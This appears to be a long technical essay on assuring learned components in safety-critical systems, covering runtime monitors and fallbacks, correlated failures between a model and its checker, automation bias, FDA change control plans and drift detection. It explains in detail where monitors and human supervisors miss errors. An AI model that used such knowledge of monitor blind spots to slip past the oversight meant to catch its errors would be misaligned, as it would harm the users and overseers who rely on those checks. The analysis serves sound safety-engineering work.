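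More thorough testing would have confirmed that the code met its requirements. A higher severity rating could have changed the design, because aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the reading rises, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

A defender of development assurance can fairly reply that hazard analysis is part of the process, so the accidents show a process done badly. But an assessor who only checked whether the documents were complete would have found a hazard, a rating and a stated reason for the rating. Finding the problem required questioning that reason. Tan makes the broader point that a check can be sound with respect to a written specification that fails to capture what people need, and cites Zave and Jackson's argument that a specification satisfies the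 real requirement only in combination with facts about the world. For MCAS, the relevant fact was how pilots react to several alarms at once.

The runway detector could fail in the same way. Suppose an airport marks a closed taxiway with a cross painted on the ground instead of a No Entry sign. A network that finds every No Entry sign would give no warning there, even if its data, training and tests were all faultless. *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a regulatory notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, recommends taking particular care to explain how the evidence shows that a system meets the intent of its users' requirements. For learned components, that evidence includes the hazard analysis, the data requirements and the approach to learning.

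### Errors that no feasible test would reveal

The best argument for inspecting the process is that some faults are easy to see on paper and almost impossible to find by testing. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the Boeing 787 could lose all its main electrical power if its generator control units had been switched on together and left running for 248 days. A counter inside each unit would overflow, and all the units would shut down their generators at once. The period fits a common type of counter that runs in hundredths of a second and has room for 2³¹ of them:

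2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.6 days

Thousands of ordinary test flights would not have exposed this fault, because no flight lasts the eight months it takes to appear. A reviewer who asked how large the counter could get would have found it in a few minutes. The example is also evidence against relying on reviews, because the fault got through certification and Boeing found it later in the laboratory.

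Learned components also have faults that tests miss but development records reveal. If people labelling runway images follow instructions to skip any sign partly hidden by a vehicle, the network will learn to ignore such signs, and a test labelled the same way will not count this as an error. Anyone who reads the instructions can spot the problem. The training log can also reveal that a team used the test set to choose its network, which the test score alone cannot.

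A fixed process can also stop engineers from accepting a result too readily because it looks good. Tan tried this on the design of part of an aircraft wing, using an AI system to write the program that generated its shape. The program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked favourable. Such calculations divide the part into small pieces, and the calculated stresses should settle on stable values as the pieces get smaller. The evidence that they had settled did not meet rules fixed beforehand, so the stress criteria did not pass automatically and an engineer had to judge them.

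A fault found by inspection gives the authority a definite reason to withhold a licence, but a clean inspection is harder to interpret because its value depends on how many faults the inspectors would have noticed. An authority could measure this by planting errors. If it hid 50 wrong labels in a copy of the data set and the inspectors reported 40, they would seem to catch about four-fifths of such errors. Measuring their chance of questioning an assumption like Boeing's would require a different trial, with a plausible but mistaken hazard rating hidden among the documents.

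## When monitors and fallbacks reduce what the model must prove

Some of a network's errors will stay hidden however carefully a developer tests it and inspects its training data. A designer can add a second mechanism that blocks a wrong output before it does harm. The authority then assesses the whole system, so the developer has less to prove about the network alone.

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). A high-performance controller, here a neural network, proposes an action. A runtime monitor checks whether the action or the state of the system is safe. If not, the monitor switches control to a simpler safe controller, the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need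 not do the same job as the network. If the network has to steer a car through a busy junction, for example, the fallback only has to stop the car.

Nesti and colleagues tried the design on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor balances upright. For the pendulum, the set of angles and speeds from which the simple controller can still recover can be calculated with conventional mathematics, and the monitor takes over before the pendulum leaves that set. By a similar calculation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres, so the monitor must act while an obstacle is at least 43 metres away.

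Engineers can write the monitor's rule as ordinary code, trace it to a hazard and test every branch. They also have to show that the network cannot disable the monitor. Nesti and colleagues run the network and monitor in separate virtual machines, so a crash or late output on the network's side does not stop the monitor. But both virtual machines share one chip, so a fault in the chip could stop both.

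### What a checker is worth

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, and the checker misses one in 100 of those errors. The combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand

Showing this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 demands without a dangerous outcome. Testing the parts separately appears to require far less testing, at about 3,000 demands for the model and 300 errors for the checker.

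But the 10⁻² has to be the checker's miss rate on demands that the model gets wrong. If glare or fog tends to defeat both the model and the checker, the checker might miss half of the model's errors, even if it misses only one hazard in 100 overall. It would then only halve the model's error rate, to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is fifty times the 10⁻⁵ expected if the two failed independently.

Engineers have to test the checker on the model's actual errors, which are scarce. If the model makes one error in 1,000 demands, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 demands, as many as testing the model and checker together. Testing the checker separately reduces the work only if the developer can find realistic errors with fewer demands, for instance by concentrating on hard cases in a simulator, and can show that they resemble the errors in real use.

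Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, roughly estimates how much protection to expect. Studies of systems with several differently designed programs suggest that diversity reduces dangerous failures by a factor of 100 at most, and human intervention under stress may reduce accidents by another factor of 10. The lowest failure rate that testing can usually show is about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Both reductions together would lower that to 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which is a hundred times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

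### Failures with a shared cause

Designers often give the checker a different kind of sensor from the model's so that the two don't fail together. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared the misses of a camera-only detector and a laser-only detector on 187,544 objects in recorded traffic. The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent and the laser detector 39.8 per cent. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object about 21 per cent of the time, but this happened for 31.2 per cent of objects.

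The laser detector missed 40 per cent of all objects, but as a checker for the camera it would have missed 58 per cent of the objects the camera missed. Distance partly explains the difference, because both detectors miss most objects more than 50 metres away. But even within 10 metres, the laser detector missed 16 per cent of all objects and 28 per cent of those the camera had missed. Other detectors would give different numbers.

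A given correlation between failures multiplies the joint failure rate by more when failures are rare. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two components that each fail 5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.298. They fail together 6.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If each failed once in 1,000 times, the same correlation would make joint failures about 300 times as frequent as under independence.

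Some shared causes are unrelated to what the sensors can detect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the reported positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a slippery road impairs both the car's steering and the emergency braking that should compensate. According to *GURU* (2026), nuclear engineers worry most about software faults shared by all identical copies of a control system, and their established defence is to use different designs.

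A monitor's miss rate can also rise when the model gets better. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired a neural network that drove a simulated car with a monitor that used laser data and conventional code to brake for obstacles. They tested the same monitor with the network at five stages of training. In denser traffic without the monitor, the car crashed 0.69 times per kilometre with an earlier version of the network and 0.51 times with a later one. But the monitor prevented 75 per cent of the earlier version's crashes and only 60 per cent of the later version's, so the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre. The network had probably learned to avoid the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing.

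An assessor who assumed that the monitor was as effective as before would have underestimated the accident rate by 39 per cent, on average, across four traffic levels. The simulated cars were far too dangerous for real roads, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur.

### Storing the model's known errors

A checker can catch every error if its designers can list them all beforehand. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, applies this idea to aircraft collision avoidance. As with ACAS Xu, a neural network serves as a compressed copy of a large table of correct advice. The developers run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if there is no entry.

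The developers built one system that advises turns and another that advises climbs and descents. On average, the networks gave the right advice for 99.65 per cent of table entries in the first system and 97.77 per cent in the second, and stored corrections covered the rest. The networks were trained and tested on the same data, which would normally invalidate the result but does not here, because the table contains every case the network has to reproduce.

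The complete systems take up about 5 megabytes for turns and 234 megabytes for climbs and descents. The study compares them with a table-based system of more than 4 gigabytes, but that figure is for a fuller version of the problem, so the comparison is too favourable. The simplified turning system has only about 2.2 million entries. At one byte of advice per entry, a plain table would need 2.2 megabytes, less than half the size of the safety net. A plain table for climbs and descents would need about 36 megabytes, although the study estimates that more compact storage could shrink that system's safety net to about 21 megabytes. The study therefore shows that the design reproduces the table correctly, but not that it saves memory. A saving is more likely at full scale, where the table has many more entries, but the developers have not built that version.

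The guarantee also covers only the situations listed in the table. The software treats a real encounter as the nearest listed one, and the listed directions are nine degrees apart. More importantly, the method needs a complete, finite table of correct answers. Nobody can write such a table for camera images of runway signs, so the method cannot work for the sign detector.

### How well monitors recognise unfamiliar inputs

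Without a list of errors, a monitor has to look for indirect signs that the model may be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approved limits. An unfamiliar-input monitor compares properties of the image, such as brightness and colour, with those of the training images. A model-error monitor examines values inside the network and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct answers in training.

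The network failed to meet a strict standard for locating the runway on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. The table is calculated from these results.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
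| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the error rate among accepted images hardly fell. The unfamiliar-input monitor did barely better than one that rejected images at random, which would reject errors and correct outputs at the same rate. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues had already found in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) that such monitors were often no better than chance.

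The unfamiliar-input monitor was more useful when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60 per cent of images and the monitor rejected all of them. But with medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. Dario and colleagues chose a simple method to illustrate the idea, and they conclude that all three monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

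A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when a detector will miss a person, rather than to flag unfamiliar images. This targets the dangerous error directly, but the monitor is also learned, so its own miss rate needs evidence.

### A car, a landing aircraft and a diagnostic tool

Much of the safety case can rest on a checker and fallback rather than on the model if the system has a safe state to go to, the checker can detect danger without solving the model's whole task, and users can tolerate the false interventions. Real systems often meet these conditions only some of the time.

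Braking is usually safe for a car on a city street, but not in a motorway lane. The checker's task can be much simpler than driving, because laser data can reveal a solid object in the car's path without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex design to a car's perception. A check for solid objects won't help with a child who is about to run into the road, because avoiding the child requires predicting what the child will do.

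False interventions are also dangerous in a car, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation raised false alerts in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps. At ten steps a second, that averages two to six alerts a minute, though many probably belonged to the same episode. These alerts did not operate the brakes in the simulation, so its crash rates leave out any harm they would have caused.

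For most of the approach, a landing aircraft has a good fallback because it can climb away and try again, though this is less safe when fuel is low. A checker that needs no image recognition could compare the runway position that the network estimates from camera images with a map and the aircraft's satellite position. But if the airline wants the camera for landings without satellite signals, the checker won't work on the landings where it is most needed.

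An airline can accept an occasional unnecessary climb, which uses extra time and fuel. But the three monitors in Dario and colleagues' test rejected 41 per cent of all images, so an aircraft that climbed away at the first rejection would almost never land. The system could wait for several rejections in a row, but this would delay its response to a real error, and false rejections may also persist from one image to the next.

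A program that reads medical scans can withhold its result and leave the scan to a radiologist. This is safe if the radiologist can read it soon enough, which may not be possible for a suspected stroke. Simple checks can identify a blurred image, the wrong body part or a patient younger than any in the training data, but not a missed tumour, because that requires reading the scan. The program therefore needs almost as much evidence about missed tumours as it would without these checks, unless a person looks at every scan.

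### The human supervisor as a fallback

Like any other monitor, a person who supervises an AI system will miss some errors, and somebody has to measure how often. Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS shows why this measurement is necessary.

Supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

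| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers gave a wrong rating in 54.5 per cent of cases where the suggestion was wrong. A supervisor with that miss rate would reduce the rate of dangerous errors only from 1 in 1,000 demands to about 1 in 2,000, the same as the checker that shares half of the model's failures. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions might trust the system even more, but the experiment did not test this.

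Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult a chatbot on six invented cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given correct advice. Experience seems to help in some tasks. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for 84.0 per cent of breast-imaging cases when the AI estimate was correct and 67.3 per cent when it was wrong, but the most advanced trainees' performance held steady.

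How well a human supervisor checks results also depends on how the work is set up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A supervisor who can accept a result with one click but must write a reason to reject it could therefore correct fewer errors.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both military cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A supervisor who overrules a correct warning can cause an accident that the system would have prevented, so an assessor needs to measure both kinds of error.

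A hospital could plant errors to test how often its radiologists miss wrong results, provided that it corrects the errors before they affect a patient. An authority could test data inspectors in the same way. To show with 95 per cent confidence that radiologists miss no more than one wrong result in 100, the hospital would need them to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. If one case in 100 contained a planted error, the trial would need 30,000 cases. A much smaller trial could expose a poor safeguard, since 50 planted errors would be enough to show that the radiologists were missing about half.

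## What happens to the evidence when the system or its use is changed

Tests, proofs and development records describe one version of a system in one operating domain. When manufacturers retrain a car's neural network, move it to a cheaper chip or deploy the car in another city, the licence rests on evidence about a slightly different system or domain.

Some of that evidence carries over easily. The hazard analysis of the runway alert stays valid as long as the alert does the same job, and the developer can reuse the labelled test images, though not the old scores. A proof of robustness holds only for the weights that the verifier checked, but repeating the proof may take seconds. In aviation, even a change of hardware reopens part of the assessment. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that under EASA's guidance, earlier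 certification does not automatically carry over to a new platform for running the network. The change requires an impact analysis to determine which objectives the applicant must meet again.

### Better on average, worse where it used to work

Suppose a developer retrains the runway-sign network and runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images, each containing a sign (all figures are invented).

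| | New version finds the sign | New version misses the sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version found it** | 8,800 | 200 |
| **Old version missed it** | 400 | 600 |

The miss rate has fallen from 10 to 8 per cent, but the new version misses 200 signs that the old one found. Training reduces the total error over all the examples, so a change that corrects 400 mistakes and introduces 200 new ones still counts as an improvement.

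The new mistakes may also be concentrated in one place. If 1,000 of the images come from a single airport, the miss rate there could rise from 5 to 20 per cent while the overall rate improves. By Pai's binomial formula, a component with a 20 per cent miss rate will fail to confirm about one sign in 260, roughly twenty times the permitted rate. Crews there would be worse off, and they might have come to rely on the alert because it used to work.

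An assessor should therefore ask for this table, broken down by operating condition, and set a separate limit on newly broken cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an update breaks no more than one working case in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 cases that the old version got right, and the new version must get all of them right too. The developer also has to replace the cases periodically, because they otherwise gradually become training data.

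The rest of the system needs retesting as well. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, a monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the network it checked improved, because the network now made different mistakes.

### Fixed models, periodic updates and continuous learning

Some models stay fixed while in service. Others are updated periodically, with the developer retraining and testing the model before each release. With continuous learning, the model's weights change during use.

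EASA's proposal allows periodic updates but excludes continuous learning from safety-related systems. The agency told Halldale that learning should happen offline, that new versions should go through a controlled, documented change process, and that monitoring in service should detect any deviations. It described the exclusion as a deliberate limit for now.

The exclusion follows from how learning assurance works, because its evidence applies to one particular set of weights. If the weights change on the first flight, the evidence no longer applies to the network in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the same concern about what it calls "learning" AI, as distinct from "learned" AI. Such systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", according to the FAA's roadmap for AI safety, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety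 in aircraft*. The FAA's first approvals will focus on models that stay fixed after deployment. One early case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company and the FAA have agreed on a method of showing compliance for it.

Continuous learning also needs a source of correct answers. A runway camera system might use a pilot's lack of reaction as confirmation that there was no sign. If the pilot had overlooked the sign, the network would learn to ignore it too, and would no longer protect the pilot from missing such signs.

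The exclusion still allows aircraft to benefit from experience in service. An airline can collect images from its whole fleet, have experts label them and send them to the manufacturer for retraining. The aircraft receive the retrained system a few months later, after someone has tested it.

American medical regulation is more permissive. The FDA's guidance on planned changes covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. But its conditions still require tests with pass marks fixed in advance, so a device that retrained itself overnight would need a reliable way to test itself before it was next used.

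### The FDA's change control plan

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. That is slow for a maker who wants to retrain a model several times a year, and the agency proposed an alternative in 2019. The maker submits a change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Congress wrote this arrangement into law for all kinds of devices in 2022. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August, which replaced a December 2024 version of the same title.

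The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change and the performance expected after it. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the pass marks. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and explains how the protocol limits the risks. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), which covered the December 2024 version, officials said that a plan should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Smaller changes go through the maker's ordinary quality system.

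Before releasing an update, the maker must check that the description lists the change, and that the update followed the protocol's methods and met its pass marks. If so, the maker records the analysis and releases the update. If not, the ordinary rules apply, which usually require a new submission. The FDA authorises the plan with a specific version of the device, so if the maker makes some other significant change, the FDA must authorise the plan again for the changed device.

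Suppose a program alerts specialists to a suspected stroke on a brain scan. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the network on images from additional models of scanner, provided that the network design, patient population and kind of alert stay the same. The protocol requires a test on 400 new scans of stroke patients, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The program must find at least 90 per cent of the strokes overall and at least 85 per cent on each type of scanner. In the impact assessment, the main risk is that training on new scanners will make the program worse on old ones, and the safeguard is the separate pass mark for each type of scanner.

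The maker retrains the network with scans from a new machine. The updated program finds 374 of the 400 strokes, or 93.5 per cent, and passes on every type of scanner, so the maker can release it without a new submission.

Next, the maker wants hospitals to skip the radiologist's review for scans that the program classifies as normal. The network is the same, but a radiologist would no longer check those scans for strokes the program missed. The plan doesn't list this use, so the maker needs a new submission however well the program scores.

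A third update adds another scanner, which the plan allows, but the program now finds only 80 per cent of strokes on the oldest machines, which is below the pass mark. The maker can't release the update under the plan, and can't lower the pass mark to 80 per cent, because the FDA authorised the mark as part of the plan.

### How strict a plan is

Plans are optional, and the FDA says most submissions it has reviewed with a plan were for devices that use machine learning. Their value depends on details that are easy to overlook. In the stroke example, a pass mark of 90 per cent means finding 360 of 400 strokes. A version whose true detection rate is only 88 per cent would pass by luck about one time in eight. If the maker tested eight such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance of at least one passing would be about 65 per cent. A stricter plan would require the lower end of the confidence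 interval to be above 90 per cent and the maker to report the versions that failed.

Outsiders may find it hard to check such details. The FDA's public summaries often mention no clinical study even of the original device, so they are unlikely to show how demanding the device's future tests will be.

### When old miles count for a new version

A change control plan avoids a new submission, but the maker still has to test each update, and for rare failures the tests are the expensive part. If a developer replaces a car's software after 69 million miles without a death, starting again from zero would be wasteful, but it would be reckless to assume that the new software is equally safe.

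Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case. As before, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the old version meets the engineering goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor now also believes that the new version is no worse than the old one, and wants to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

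The least favourable distribution contains three cases.

| Case | Probability if 99% sure that the new version is no worse | Probability if 80% sure | Miles that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the goal | 89% | 70% | Hardly any |
| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 10% | 10% | Old and new |
| The old version is almost perfect, the new one slightly worse than human drivers | 1% | 20% | New only |

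To update these beliefs, multiply each by the probability that the case would produce the observed miles without a death. After 69 million old miles and 19 million new ones, the 99 per cent column gives

- both meet the goal: 0.89 × 0.990 ≈ 0.881
- both slightly worse than human drivers: 0.10 × 0.383 ≈ 0.038
- only the new version worse: 0.01 × 0.813 ≈ 0.008

The confidence is the first number divided by the sum of all three, or 95 per cent. So the 1 per cent doubt about the update makes 19 million miles of new driving necessary. Without that doubt, the old miles would count in full and the new version would need no new driving.

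With 80 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to around 170 million new miles (177 million if one solves the formula directly). This seems paradoxical, because the old version needed only 69 million miles to support the same claim. The new version is probably at least as safe and has the old version's record as prior evidence, yet it needs more than twice as many miles of its own.

This is because the assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions. The assessor had direct grounds for 90 per cent confidence that the old version met the goal, but the only grounds for confidence in the new version are its link to the old one. Adding the 10 per cent doubt that the old version meets the goal to the 20 per cent doubt that the new one is at least as good guarantees only 70 per cent confidence in the new version. Starting from 70 per cent, with no earlier record, the new version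 would need about 194 million miles. Counting the old version's miles reduces this by fewer than 25 million.

They save so little because of the third case. An almost perfect old version would also have driven 69 million miles without a death, so the clean record is no evidence against this case. Only the new version's miles can make this case less likely. At 80 per cent confidence, the new version must still drive at least about 160 million miles, however far the old version has driven. At 99 per cent, about 93 million old miles would be enough to approve the new version without any further driving.

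An extremely long record for the old version eventually becomes evidence against the new one. After many billions of miles without a death, the old version looks better than its engineering goal and was most likely almost perfect, in which case the update made things worse.

Zhao and colleagues say that an assessor who would rather ignore the old version and start afresh may be unwise to discard knowledge, though comparing the two results can be informative. Starting afresh brings the figure back to 69 million only if the assessor also has direct grounds for 90 per cent confidence in the new version. For example, the new version might have the same simple safety system, verified in the same way. If the assessor has such grounds, they should state that belief as well, instead of relying on the comparison alone.

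A better average score can't justify the 99 per cent figure, as the runway example showed. A record of earlier updates might, but a developer would need about 300 comparable updates, none of which made the car more dangerous, to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one in 100 does. Since deaths are too rare to compare, the developer would have to judge each update by injuries or simulated crashes and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. The 99 per cent figure may be defensible for a small update with thorough comparisons, but for a new network design an assessor would do better to plan for 170 million miles of driving rather than 19 million. At Waymo's pace of about four million miles a week, 19 million miles take about five weeks and 170 million take ten months, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the software again.

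### From winter to summer

The operating domain can change while the car stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue into spring and summer. They count scenarios instead of miles.

The claim to support is one failure in 1,000 scenarios. For each season, the assessor directly states 80 per cent confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the warmer half of the year is no more dangerous than the colder half, because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of driving in the warmer half and 14 per cent in the colder half.

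After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence is 84.4 per cent with no winter record and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

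These numbers are best taken as an illustration. The paper omits the proof, and its reported figure is supposed to be a guaranteed minimum, but the ordinary single-version formula gives a slightly lower 82.7 per cent for the 200 summer scenarios alone. The method covers only a change of conditions, and the paper leaves software updates to later work.

A count of adverse scenarios is not enough to support the belief that summer is no worse than winter. Suppose the car fails in one in 1,000 adverse winter scenarios, mostly on wet roads, but in two in 1,000 adverse summer ones, mostly in low sun (invented figures). Its overall failure rate would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 in 10,000, even though adverse scenarios had become rarer. If the car started in spring instead, there would be no comparable reason to expect winter to be as safe as summer, so its summer record would be much weaker evidence.

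### Small changes that add up

An update that would be harmless by itself can be dangerous after several others. Suppose the runway network needs 0.08 seconds for each image, and the camera takes one every 0.1 seconds. Three successive updates each add 0.01 seconds and leave the miss rate at 10 per cent per image. The network still keeps up with the camera after the first two, but after the third it needs 0.11 seconds and processes only ten images in the 1.2 seconds available instead of twelve. The component still requires six detections, so by the binomial formula it now misses about one sign in 600, eight times the permitted rate.

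A reviewer who looked only at the third update would find the same small delay as in the other two, and an accuracy test on individual images would show no change. The FDA therefore wants the impact assessment to cover the collective effect of the planned changes. For the runway component, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the test on complete approaches after every update, at full speed and on the aircraft's own hardware.

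Accuracy can also decline in small steps if each version only has to come close to the one before. The FDA requires a device with a plan to stay as safe and effective as it was without any of the changes, so the natural comparison is with the version that the agency authorised. A competitor that uses such a device as a predicate must likewise compare its new product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. This keeps versions that the agency never reviewed from becoming the standard for other products, but it doesn't stop a gradual decline from one authorised predicate to the next.

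### When a supplier changes the model

All these procedures depend on the maker knowing about the change, and it may not know when the learned component belongs to another company. In the earlier example of a hospital that uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency, the model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace it overnight under the same name. The hospital's own software hasn't changed, so nobody there starts a review.

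EASA lists sensitivity to model updates as one way AI differs from conventional software. If moving an unchanged network to a new chip requires an impact analysis, a different network certainly does. An FDA plan would suit such a replacement poorly, because the maker has to describe each change and its tests beforehand, and the supplier may not say what it will change. The two-version calculation helps little either. The supplier's own tests may have shown that the new model is better, but they probably didn't include patients describing chest pain, so the hospital has no good grounds for 99 per cent confidence, or even for 80.

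The hospital can insist on a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any replacement. It can also check the supplier's compliance by regularly running a set of test messages. If the share of urgent messages the model recognises fell from 98 to 95 per cent, a test of 500 urgent messages should produce about 25 misses instead of 10, which is enough to notice. A drop to 97.5 per cent would add only two or three misses, which could easily be chance.

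Suppliers also retire old versions, so a contract of this kind only postpones the change. The hospital needs enough notice to test the replacement, and staff who can sort the messages themselves if it fails. If the model has downloadable weights, the hospital can keep the same file for as long as it likes, so the model can't be replaced silently. But the hospital or its software provider then has to find and correct the model's faults, and each correction is another change to test.

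## How drift is detected and a licence kept valid in service

A system can also become less safe when nobody has changed it, because of drift in the conditions around it. Suppose x is an input, such as a scan, and y is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has a tumour. The probability of meeting a given pair can be written in two ways:

Pr(x, y) = Pr(x) · Pr(y | x) = Pr(y) · Pr(x | y)

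If a hospital buys a scanner with grainier images, Pr(x) changes, but the correct answer for any particular image stays the same. If a disease becomes rarer, Pr(y) changes, although the patients who have it look the same on scans as before. Pr(y | x), the probability of y given x, changes when the same input has a new correct answer. Engineers call this concept drift. For instance, a program that prescribes antibiotic creams may keep recommending one after the local bacteria have become resistant to it.

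### A rarer disease and an unchanged model

Suppose a program raises an alarm for 90 per cent of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows what happens when the disease becomes rarer.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
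| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |

The model and its error rates are unchanged, but fewer patients now have the disease, so about one alarm in four is correct, down from two in three. Doctors may start to ignore the alarms. The drop in cases also means the program misses fewer patients, so whether it has become more dangerous depends on what follows a false alarm.

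A licence that limits only sensitivity and specificity would not cover this change. The authority should also state how common the disease was in the population for which it approved the program. Sensitivity may also fall below 90 per cent, because the remaining cases may be milder and harder to detect.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor, because nobody has to know the correct answers. The maker compares recent inputs with those from the approval tests, for example by the share of scans from each type of scanner. This gives an early warning, but it can't detect concept drift, and many changes in the inputs are harmless. With enough data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. For example, if a fleet of cars records 100,000 images a day, a rise in wet-road images from 5 to 5.3 per cent is significant but probably too small to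 matter. The maker should therefore decide whether to investigate based on the size of the change, not its statistical significance.

Outputs are also available immediately, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose 10 per cent of a hospital's patients used to have the disease, and the program above goes from 135 alarms per 1,000 patients to 105. The disease may have become rarer, affecting 6.5 per cent of patients, or the program's sensitivity may have fallen to 60 per cent, so that it now misses 40 patients in every 1,000 instead of 10.

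To tell whether the disease has become rarer or the program has got worse, doctors have to test patients for whom the program raised no alarm. In a random sample of 300 of these patients, they would find about two missed cases if the disease had become rarer and about 13 if the program had got worse. If they checked only the alarms, they would confirm about 58 cases if the disease had become rarer and 60 if the program had got worse, which is too close to tell apart. Hospitals seldom test patients without alarms, because it means giving 300 apparently healthy people a full diagnostic test.

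The alternative is to wait for outcomes. A tumour that a program missed may not be found for a year or more, and by then the patient may have moved to another hospital. A maker who retrains the model every few months will already have replaced the version that missed the tumour.

Rare harms delay detection further. Suppose the rate of serious errors doubles from one to two in 10,000 patients. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year would need about nine years of complete records for a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase, using a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Makers can shorten the wait by pooling records from many hospitals, but the average may then hide a problem confined to one hospital.

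The system's own interventions can also hide a deterioration. If a dirty sensor makes a car brake unnecessarily twice as often, all the extra stops may end without a collision, and a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would think the car was avoiding more dangers. In a hospital, a correct sepsis alert may lead to early treatment that keeps the patient from ever meeting the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as false. A maker who retrains the model on such records will teach it not to raise alerts for similar patients.

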